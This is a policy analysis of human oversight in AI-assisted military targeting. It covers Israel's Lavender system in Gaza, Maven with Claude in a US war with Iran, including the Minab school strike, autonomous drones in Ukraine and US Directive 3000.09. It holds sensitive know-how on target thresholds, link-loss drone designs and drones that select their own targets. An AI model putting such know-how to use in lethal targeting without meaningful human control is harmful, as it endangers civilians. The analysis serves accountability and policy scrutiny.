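| What confirmed Lavender's rating? | The target's sex | One piece of human intelligence instead of the earlier two; at times only the target's sex, or nothing | An analyst's independent examination |
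| How many civilian deaths were acceptable for a junior militant? | Up to 15 or 20, and five for a time | About 15, according to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence | An individual assessment for each target |

Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's article to support their view that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The article shows that not every approval took seconds, but it doesn't refute Abraham. One of the Post's own sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was a man. The same source said that officers first halved the intelligence work, which the source considered acceptable in war, and "then they sometimes cut all the work".

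The army's and the newspapers' accounts can both be true if officers spent hours on some targets and seconds on junior suspects in the first weeks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) had already suggested that the two accounts were "at least partially consonant", and asked whether the army had enough analysts to examine what the software proposed.

The reported staffing suggests that the army may have had enough people to check each name for longer. According to Dwoskin, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the targeting centre. If 150 of them were on duty at any time and did nothing else, they could have given each of the 37,000 names an hour of one soldier's time in a little over ten days. It would have taken longer in practice because they also had buildings to vet. Still, commanders chose to give junior suspects less time, and the length of the list did not by itself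 force anyone to decide in 20 seconds.

The Israeli army had also removed some of the second checks. Before the war, according to Dwoskin, a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the army's list. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, officers told the Guardian that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off.

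### Numbers that decide before the reviewer does

Kahn and colleagues rightly draw attention to thresholds. A reviewer sees only the people whose ratings exceed the threshold, so whoever sets it decides how many innocent people come up for review.

Suppose a high cut-off marks 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. Lowering it adds another 10,000 with weaker ratings, 3,000 of them wrongly. The error rate is 30% among the new names and rises from 5% to 17.5% across the whole list. A sample taken before the change would still show 5%. B. said that on days without enough targets the army "attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative sometimes brought in police officers and civil defence staff. If so, the 90% accuracy in the early sample may not apply to the people the army attacked on those days.

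Pressure to produce more targets lowered the cut-off. According to B., superiors shouted, "Bring us more targets." Another officer, who had noticed that attacks were declining, added about 1,200 names to a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" without anyone senior making the decision. The system alerted the army when a marked person came home. Checking 1,200 voices for 20 seconds each takes less than seven hours, so one officer could create a day's work for a reviewer and put 1,200 households at risk.

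A fixed casualty limit can settle the outcome in the same way. One officer gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. Under a limit of 15, the strike could go ahead. After the first week the limit fell to five, B. said, and the same strike would have been forbidden until the army raised the limit again. The evidence about the Hamas member and the reviewer's 20-second check would have been the same under either limit. Tal Mimran, a former Israeli military lawyer, said that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The IDF denies that it approves casualties by category. But Breaking the Silence collected numerous soldiers' testimonies about such limits, and the New York Times separately reported a limit of 20, so the claim does not depend only on Abraham's six officers.

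Even the estimate of how many civilians were present could come from a simple rule. One soldier told the Post about a plan to bomb some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software counted the phones connected to a nearby tower and compared the result with the number of people who normally lived in the district. If occupancy was 25% or less, a building got a green light and could go to a commander for a decision. If 2,000 people normally lived in the district and the software counted 500, a building there would get a green light. But if the count missed another 500 people, such as children without phones and adults with flat batteries, half the population would still be there.

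The commander might not have known to be cautious. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and findings from human analysts.

The people who choose these settings are responsible for them, but the settings don't give them control over each strike. A commander who sets a limit of 15 has the authority to spare a family but doesn't know which family is at home, and the officer listening to the phone, who knows more about the house, can't change the limit.

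### Maven in the war with Iran

The pace of the strikes in Iran is much better documented than the review of their targets. The first day's strikes covered more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to CSIS. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. By 9 April, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had counted more than 13,000 targets, according to Vision of Humanity. That averages about 317 a day, or 13 an hour.

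Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said they relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. The version in use included Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them.

Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes Claude as only one part of Maven, the more important system. It calls the frequent headlines crediting Claude with choosing the targets mistaken, "though not without some basis in reality". Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) also treats Claude as a component of a much larger system, and presents speed as the greater concern. Reviewers need to know which component produced a recommendation to judge which mistake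 is more likely. A language model might summarise a report wrongly, whereas image-recognition software might mistake a bus for a launcher.

Under American doctrine, a planned target goes through several stages of human review. Analysts develop the target, others vet the intelligence, planners and lawyers check the target against the law and the rules of engagement, specialists estimate the civilian harm, and a commander approves the strike. Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, and Admiral Cooper has said that humans would always make the final decisions. Neither official said how many reviewers there were or how long they took. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven, declined to comment to Al-Monitor on the system's performance.

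Tech Brew reported a worry that human oversight was becoming a rubber stamp. The pace alone doesn't prove this, but the planners' stated aims give some reason for concern. An article in the journal of JAPCC, a military air-power centre, proposes raising targeting capacity more than tenfold "without requiring more human targeteers". If the same staff handle ten times as many targets, a person who used to spend 30 minutes on each has three. That is harmless if software has taken over only the searching and typing, but dangerous if people have less time to check each target. The article also calls for commanders, lawyers and politicians to become comfortable with "limited, and sometimes no, direct human involvement".

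Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the US government had also ended a programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025, before the war. More than a dozen current and former national security staff said it had also broadened the categories of people and things that forces may attack and let lower-ranking commanders authorise lethal force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement", according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. Even a careful reviewer who follows looser rules will approve strikes that the old rules would have forbidden.

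### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the toll at 175 or more and reported that the Pentagon had attributed the strike to a "targeting error".

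EconoTimes also summarises a Bloomberg investigation into how the school became a target. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. They said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

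If this account is right, the original mistake came from a wrong label already in the records, not from AI. An officer working from a paper list could have sent missiles to the same address. AI may have made the mistake harder to catch by shortening the preparation and making the recommendation look more reliable than the record behind it. A second officer reading the same record would have been little help, but someone looking at recent photographs of the site might have noticed a school. Planners had reason to strike many places at once while they had surprise, but because the building was fixed, they had plenty of time to check it before the war began.

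The official findings could confirm or refute this. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. It had not published the results by 23 October 2026, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections to publish them. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. His view is compatible with Bloomberg's account, in which people approved a target that Maven had recommended.

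Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the software compares old records with new imagery and flags the differences, but if it relies only on the same records, it will repeat their errors.

### Mistakes without AI

People made similar errors long before Maven. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. Several databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old site. In August 2021, American analysts watched a man's car in Kabul for about eight hours and concluded that he was preparing an attack. The drone strike that followed killed ten civilians, seven of them children. More time wouldn't necessarily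 have saved them, because the analysts interpreted whatever they saw as confirmation.

AI might therefore improve on human targeting. The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made targeting more accurate, but it has not published data that would let anyone check this. Mimran called AI a game-changer for pace but doubted that it was one for quality. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise concludes that Israel's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy, though it acknowledges that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

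The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) used records from the monitoring group Airwars, and *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

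If the later strikes had been as deadly as the earlier ones, about 60 civilians would have died. So the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven may not have caused either increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. The figures don't support the claim that AI reduced harm, but they can't establish that AI increased it. Accuracy per strike is also an incomplete measure, because software that halved the deaths per strike but allowed three times as many strikes would raise total deaths by half.

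Even in a single strike, it can be hard to separate the machine's part from the human's. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who died, were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. In this account, a person judged that the people in the vehicle were a threat, but without Maven, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there.

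### Testimony, denials and records

Anonymous testimony can establish that something happened but not how often. It is stronger evidence that something happened when a witness admits to their own conduct, as B. did. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his usual practice, while Abraham's other sources describe similar shortcuts but give no time. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the accounts of +972's unnamed sources. The officers had a good reason to stay anonymous, since Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without approval. But outsiders can't tell whether any of them also spoke to the Post, so the two investigations may be less independent than they look.

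Official denials are better evidence of what the rules were than of what officers did. The IDF's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" describes a directive. The Tor crew near Tehran also had a directive, which required approval before a launch. Official statements are most useful when they concede something. In November 2023, the IDF acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a text in the AI Incident Database.

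Records would do more to settle the dispute than further interviews. Approval times, broken down by type of target and by week, would show whether 20 seconds was typical for junior suspects. The records would have to cover every stage of review, because a quick approval could still be sound if another analyst had already spent an hour on the file.

Rejection rates would show the most errors reviewers could have caught. If 10% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers reject 2% of all proposals, they can't have caught more than a fifth of the errors, even if every rejection was justified. A higher rejection rate would be less informative, because reviewers might be rejecting valid targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that after the 2021 fighting in Gaza, an American think tank found that Israel's AI had plenty of data on what counted as a target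 but lacked data on what analysts had rejected. If the army had kept usable records of rejections, it could have used them to train the software and test the reviewers.

The third kind of record lists approvals that someone later withdrew and the reason for each withdrawal. A withdrawal because the target had moved reveals little about the quality of the review. But if someone withdrew an approval because an analyst found that the man was a paramedic, that would show that a later check had caught what an earlier one missed.

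All three depend on the logs recording which targets came from AI. The Post's sources suggest that Israeli reports did not always record this, and the number of American strikes that used Maven's algorithms remains classified. But disclosure is possible: in early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes in the Middle East, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from them, Airwars reports.

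An armed force that didn't want to publish its logs could let outside reviewers with security clearances re-examine a random sample of approvals. At an hour per approval, ten people could review 400 in about a week. They would need new imagery and the original intercepts as well as the file the first officer saw. With that file alone, they would probably repeat the officer's mistakes, such as approving a strike on a school.

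## Reports from Ukraine on drones that attack without a live link

In Ukraine, enemy jamming often determines whether a drone operator can check a target at all, whereas in Gaza and Iran commanders on the attacking side decided how long officers had to check. Many attack drones in Ukraine send video to an operator and receive commands by radio, and jammers drown out these signals with stronger ones. An operator who loses the video can't see what has changed around the target, and one who can no longer send commands can't call off the attack.

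Jamming therefore removes an override, which leaves the drone in effect automatic, and it stops a drone that needs confirmation from attacking at all.

Electronic warfare creates strong pressure to do without a live link. RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing around 10,000 drones a month to Russian electronic warfare, according to The Independent's *Inside a frontline drone ‘laboratory’* (2024). Breaking Defense (2025) explained that a drone that needs a pilot all the way to the target crashes when it loses the signal. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, describes drones that steer by machine vision as an adaptation to this problem.

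### Three designs for link loss

Designers can prepare a drone for link loss in three main ways.

| Design | What a person chooses | When human control ends | What the drone does after link loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on | A particular object, seen on live video | When the link fails after lock-on | Completes the attack |
| Area search | An area or direction, a launch time and types of target | At launch, if the drone carries no radio | Keeps searching, then attacks what it finds |
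| Fail-safe | A particular object, with a chance to abort until impact | When the link fails, but the attack ends too | Returns, lands or disarms |

Russia's Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood, shows how lock-on works. The operator finds a target on the video and locks onto it. Software then follows the object in the camera image and corrects the drone's course, with or without a link, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The software tracks contrast and movement without recognising the object, so if a bus passed in front of the chosen truck, the drone might follow the bus.

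Choosing the target gives the operator real control if the video is clear, but the situation can change after the choice is made. Breaking Defense reports that this kind of guidance covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres of the flight. At 60 km/h, a drone takes 6 to 60 seconds to fly that distance, and an operator whose link is jammed can't respond to anything new during that time.

In September 2026, Ukraine tested lock-on equipment from seven companies. LB.ua (2026) reported that each drone had to fly 2 km, acquire a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controller. Six companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts. Some Ukrainian units use software from Swarmer, an American start-up, to direct small groups of drones. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* explains that a person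 sets the target and the drones work out which of them attacks first and when.

An area-search drone has to recognise targets as well as follow them. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare, says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that a soldier can, for example, send the drone in a certain direction and have it attack the first warehouse it sees. The soldier has chosen a direction and a type of building but may never know which warehouse the drone hit. If the drone flies 40 km at 100 km/h, it arrives 24 minutes after the soldier made that decision.

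Fail-safe drones preserve the most control. Many consumer drones fly home when they lose their signal, but published accounts of the war describe few, if any, attack drones that do so. The military objection is that an enemy with a jammer could turn back every attack. A designer could also combine the approaches, so that a drone returns if it loses the link before lock-on and completes the attack if it loses the link afterwards. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which may not select new targets after losing communications.

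Another solution is to replace the radio with a thin optical fibre, which unrolls behind the drone and carries video and commands that jammers cannot block. The Vyriy Opto 10, a Ukrainian model described in Euromaidan Press' *No radio signal, no way to jam it*, has 20 km of cable and costs about $2,000. Its operator can watch the target and abort until impact. But cable is heavy, and Beskrestnov noted that adding it to the Molniya would reduce the drone's range and warhead, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Fibre therefore weakens the claim that jamming leaves no choice but autonomy for short-range attacks, but not for attacks at 50 km.

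### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and entered a "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked without an operator. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all". He said nobody could watch any video, and he described the operation as a single trial.

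The evidence that the autonomous drones killed anyone is indirect. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them, according to AI Directory's summary of Ars Technica's coverage. To support that conclusion, the team would need images of the same ground just before the test, because artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers on that front. Most of the ten drones are also unaccounted for. If two hit soldiers, the other eight may have missed, crashed or hit something that nobody looked for.

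Kokhanovskyy makes drones, so he has a commercial reason to say they work. But his story is hard to reconcile with his government's assurances about human control, which makes it less likely that he invented the whole test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) wrote in June that a manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings. Two months later, the same journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discussed what would follow "if confirmed". The later wording is better because the manufacturer's statement is the claim that needs confirming.

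If the account is accurate, the people who ran the test chose the area and the time of launch but had no control after that. Kokhanovskyy said, "Everything it sees will be killed", which would include a soldier trying to surrender or a medic treating the wounded. The law protects both, and choosing a stretch of front line without civilians would not have kept either of them safe.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

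On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

The drone was an autonomous version of the Molniya, flying in a group of about six that sent out no radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Officials said the module in the drone that struck was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used to navigate and its code for recognising targets.

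On 3 July, before the deaths, Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun using this version "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). He also warned that drone detectors, which listen for radio signals, would no longer protect people.

According to The Insider, Russian operators sent the drone to that particular station, and its AI, which had been trained to recognise propane tanks, then chose a target there. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the target. The investigators' conclusion that software chose the target therefore applies to what the drone was attacking, not to what it hit. The three people died because of a navigation failure during an attack the software was directing.

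The people who chose the target put civilians at risk, since drivers and staff could be expected at a petrol station in a city. The lack of a live link mattered only if an operator watching the video would have steered around the building, or seen people sheltering and turned the drone away. An operator willing to attack that station might have done neither, but the design made it impossible for anyone to redirect the drone in the last seconds.

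### What the wreckage leaves open

Each piece of physical evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the headlines about killer drones.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna or modem | Nobody could steer the drone or call it back | Whether a person had chosen the exact object before launch |
| Nvidia module | The drone had enough computing power to recognise objects | Whether it used that power to navigate, track or select |
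| Stored terrain images | The drone could find its way by camera | How it attacked once it arrived |
| Code for types of target | Someone had prepared it to recognise those types | Which object it selected on this flight |

A weapon can fly without a link and still attack only what a person chose. Tomahawk cruise missiles were comparing stored images with the ground below them in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. The study adds that a computer the size of a credit card can keep a drone on a target its operator has chosen, while detecting and classifying targets takes something more like Nvidia's Jetson module. The presence of a Jetson therefore makes it more plausible that a weapon selects its own targets, but doesn't prove it. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in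 Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists the Jetson in several different weapons.

The code is the strongest evidence that the software could select targets, but also the hardest for outsiders to check. Times reporters saw and photographed the modules in two drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people did not appear in the article. The account of what the code did comes from experts on one side of the war. A recording of what the camera saw and which object the software marked in the final seconds would settle the matter, but an explosion usually destroys any recording, so investigators learn most from drones that malfunction. An intercepted Molniya also carried a circuit meant to blow it up if anyone opened the cover, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026).

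CSIS describes an earlier incident, in May 2025, in which seven V2U drones, another Russian type, left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked together. It treats this as autonomous target selection by a group. But CSIS also reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-phone modems, so an operator could have been in contact with the drones in May. The V2Us recovered in October and November had no modems and are much better evidence of a weapon that nobody can call back.

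Manufacturers' claims also need checking. ZALA Aero, a Russian manufacturer, said its Lancet drones had hit fast Ukrainian boats. Reports of upgraded software suggested that AI had guided the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. Kronshtadt, another Russian company, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it had fielded any.

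### Official positions and actual numbers

Ukraine's government says that a human decides on each strike. The Ministry of Defence repeated this when it announced the September trials in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Tsvok, who heads the country's defence AI centre, told AP in April that the aim was efficiency rather than "100% autonomy". Euromaidan Press reported in July that he still wanted a human to make the final decision.

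Recognition software once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, according to an interview in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Nobody died, but the mistake persuaded the people involved to keep human confirmation, more for safety than for ethics. DevDroid left automatic fire off its machine guns for the same reason.

Other Ukrainian statements suggest a move toward less human control. Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office, called in April for drones that can identify targets independently, according to Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets by themselves, Meduza reported. It added that nobody had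 reported deaths from those attacks. A promise that a human decides on each strike allows lock-on, but it allows the Crimea tests only if launching the drone counts as the decision. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found in March 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, so it is hard to say whether a test breaks the policy.

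Russian diplomats at the UN talks in Geneva have accepted that humans should control such weapons but argued that each state should decide how. The draft AI law that Russia's government put out for discussion in March 2026 exempts defence and security, CSIS reports.

Lock-on has spread quickly. According to Breaking Defense, only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance. By September 2026, the defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, though it gave no starting number. CSIS says that all of Russia's mass-produced Molniya drones now have basic AI, and it cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025. That count covers drones that could finish an attack without a link, whether or not they had to.

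Nobody has published a comparable count for area search. Beskrestnov's "en masse" is one official's description of one region, though he has also reported V2U attacks on petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 analysis, describes full autonomy as still rare and says that most systems use AI to navigate, avoid collisions or home in on a target. Area search is probably now a regular Russian tactic in a few places but still a small share of all drone attacks.

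### Whether choosing the area is enough

Soldiers have good reasons to want drones that work without a link. They lose drones to jamming, and fewer operators would die if they could launch a drone and leave. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, and that many front-line units have only 50 to 60% of their authorised strength.

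How far this argument supports area search depends on when the link fails. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jammers cut the link to 60 of them, 45 after the operator has chosen a target and 15 before. Piloted drones would complete 40 attacks, lock-on drones 85 and area-search drones up to 100. Here lock-on provides most of the military benefit, and a person still chooses every target. If jammers cut all 60 links before the operator had chosen a target, lock-on would add nothing. Area search also allows attacks on moving targets far behind the front. According to the Molfar study, such attacks would otherwise need satellites or a chain of radio relays.

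When critics say that area search gives up human control, its defenders fairly point out that somebody still chooses where and when to launch. Armies have long accepted this argument for artillery, whose crews seldom see the people they hit. But a shell lands near where the crew aimed it, usually within a minute or two, whereas a drone that searches can attack something the crew never considered.

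This form of control depends mainly on how well the crew can exclude civilians, so the choice of area can matter more than the quality of the AI. Suppose software recognises 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 10% of civilian ones for military, and that drones attack everything it marks as military. On a stretch of front with ten military vehicles and one civilian car, about 1% of the attacks would be on civilians. On a city road with ten military vehicles and 90 civilian ones, half would be. Even if better software mistook only 1% of civilian vehicles for military, about 9% of the attacks in the city would be on civilians, still far more than the 1% at the front with the worse software.

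Interceptor drones are the easiest case. Ukraine's Octopus, which destroys incoming attack drones, does not need a person to approve each interception, according to The Cipher Brief. Its targets have nobody aboard, and crews can limit where it flies. The Zaporizhzhia case is near the other extreme, because no launch time could have ensured that a city petrol station was empty.

The Molfar study argues that even a 25% error rate would not matter militarily if the weapons are cheap and numerous enough. At that rate, 250 of every 1,000 drones would attack the wrong thing. The attacker could compensate by launching more, but that would not undo the harm to people hit by mistake.

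Lawyers disagree about who is responsible for those mistakes. Some argue that commanders remain responsible for whatever they launch and for the precautions they took beforehand. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, replies that once jamming cuts the link, only the decisions made before launch can count, and that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He says the operators in Zaporizhzhia chose "a target category, not a victim". That is true of the propane tanks, but the operators also chose the petrol station, and a court could ask what they knew about who would be there.

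## What rules require and what reformers propose

The United States published the first detailed national policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither version requires a person to approve each strike. How much human control the policy guarantees therefore depends largely on what that phrase means.

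### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment." Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that this leaves unclear what level is appropriate and who decides.

Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the West Point experiment, was in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the directive deliberately omits the words "human in the loop". It requires an informed human decision before the use of force, and that decision can come well before the weapon picks its target. For example, in a future air battle without communications, a commander might authorise an attack and an operator might launch a missile. The missile would then search for a target with image-recognition software, and nobody could call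 it back. Horowitz counts the authorisation and the launch as the human judgement, as with today's radar-guided missiles.

Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would be a harder case than a missile that hunts aircraft or ships, because it would encounter so many kinds of targets and situations. It would probably need much more supervision and a narrower mission.

There is a good case for a flexible standard, because a rule that someone must approve every shot would outlaw the automatic modes that ships use against mass attacks. But it is hard to tell when anyone has broken one. If one commander gives officers 20 minutes for each target and another gives them 20 seconds, both can say that the level of judgement was appropriate.

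The directive is more exact about what counts as choosing a target. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks for a semi-autonomous weapon to attack, but a tank model is not a "specific target group". A drone that attacks any tank of that model it finds in a valley is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose both the valley and the model. A drone that a soldier sends to hit the first warehouse it detects is also autonomous.

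The rules also exclude systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, probably falls outside them, so the rules do little to help an officer working through a list of targets at headquarters. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the rules.

### Switching off and losing the link

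The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. The controls must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. They must also come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A console that met this standard might have prevented the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

But an operator may not be able to use a weapon's switch-off procedure during an attack. Only "operator-supervised" weapons must, by definition, let someone end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Other autonomous weapons may be impossible to recall after launch, like Horowitz's missile.

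The 2012 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version has no separate clause on link loss, but two other provisions cover part of the gap. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would no longer count as semi-autonomous and would have to meet the rules for autonomous weapons. Every weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area that fit what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator, so a drone that has lost its link must stop.

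Pentagon policy requires an autonomous drone to stop when it reaches its limits on time or area, but not when it loses its link. Suppose a commander allows a drone to search a 5 km square for 20 minutes, and a jammer cuts the link after three. The drone may keep searching for another 17 minutes, even if other vehicles have since driven into the square. The limits still restrict what can be fielded. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the geographic limit was new in 2023 and that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon with no bounds in time or space.

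### Senior review and its waiver

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The officials check that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, that its tests are realistic and that someone will monitor it for changes in its use or surroundings. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or setting requires a new review. An American company could not simply send out an update that added automatic fire to a remotely controlled gun, as DevDroid could in Ukraine.

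The Pentagon's rules exempt supervised defences that fire only at objects, such as Phalanx, from senior review. The 2012 version of the rules limited this exemption to defences with people nearby, who could shut a faulty weapon down by hand. According to Scharre, the Pentagon can now put a defence like Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. Its supervisor would depend on a communications link that an enemy could jam.

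The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts or require the Pentagon to announce it. A waiver leaves the basic requirements for human judgement and testing in place, but it removes the check by senior officials that a weapon meets them. Soldiers losing drones to jamming every day have a fair claim to a faster process, but almost any weapon is urgent during a war, which is also when a badly designed one does the most harm.

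Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is, and no rejection of a weapon is publicly known. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual systems.

### The overdue revision

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

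The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also orders an annual review of the directive. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with new weapons, such as drones that carry no radio, but they also give officials more chances to weaken the rules. The memorandum is mostly about adopting AI faster, but it also calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. Taken literally, this standard is stricter than the directive, because nobody can correct a drone that has no link to its operator.

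A week later, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had just finished a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed it, the Pentagon could not drop the requirement on its own, but could still argue about what "appropriate" means.

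### When a supplier sets the limit

A company can also try to restrict how armed forces use its AI. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had insisted on access for "any lawful use". A lawsuit over the designation followed.

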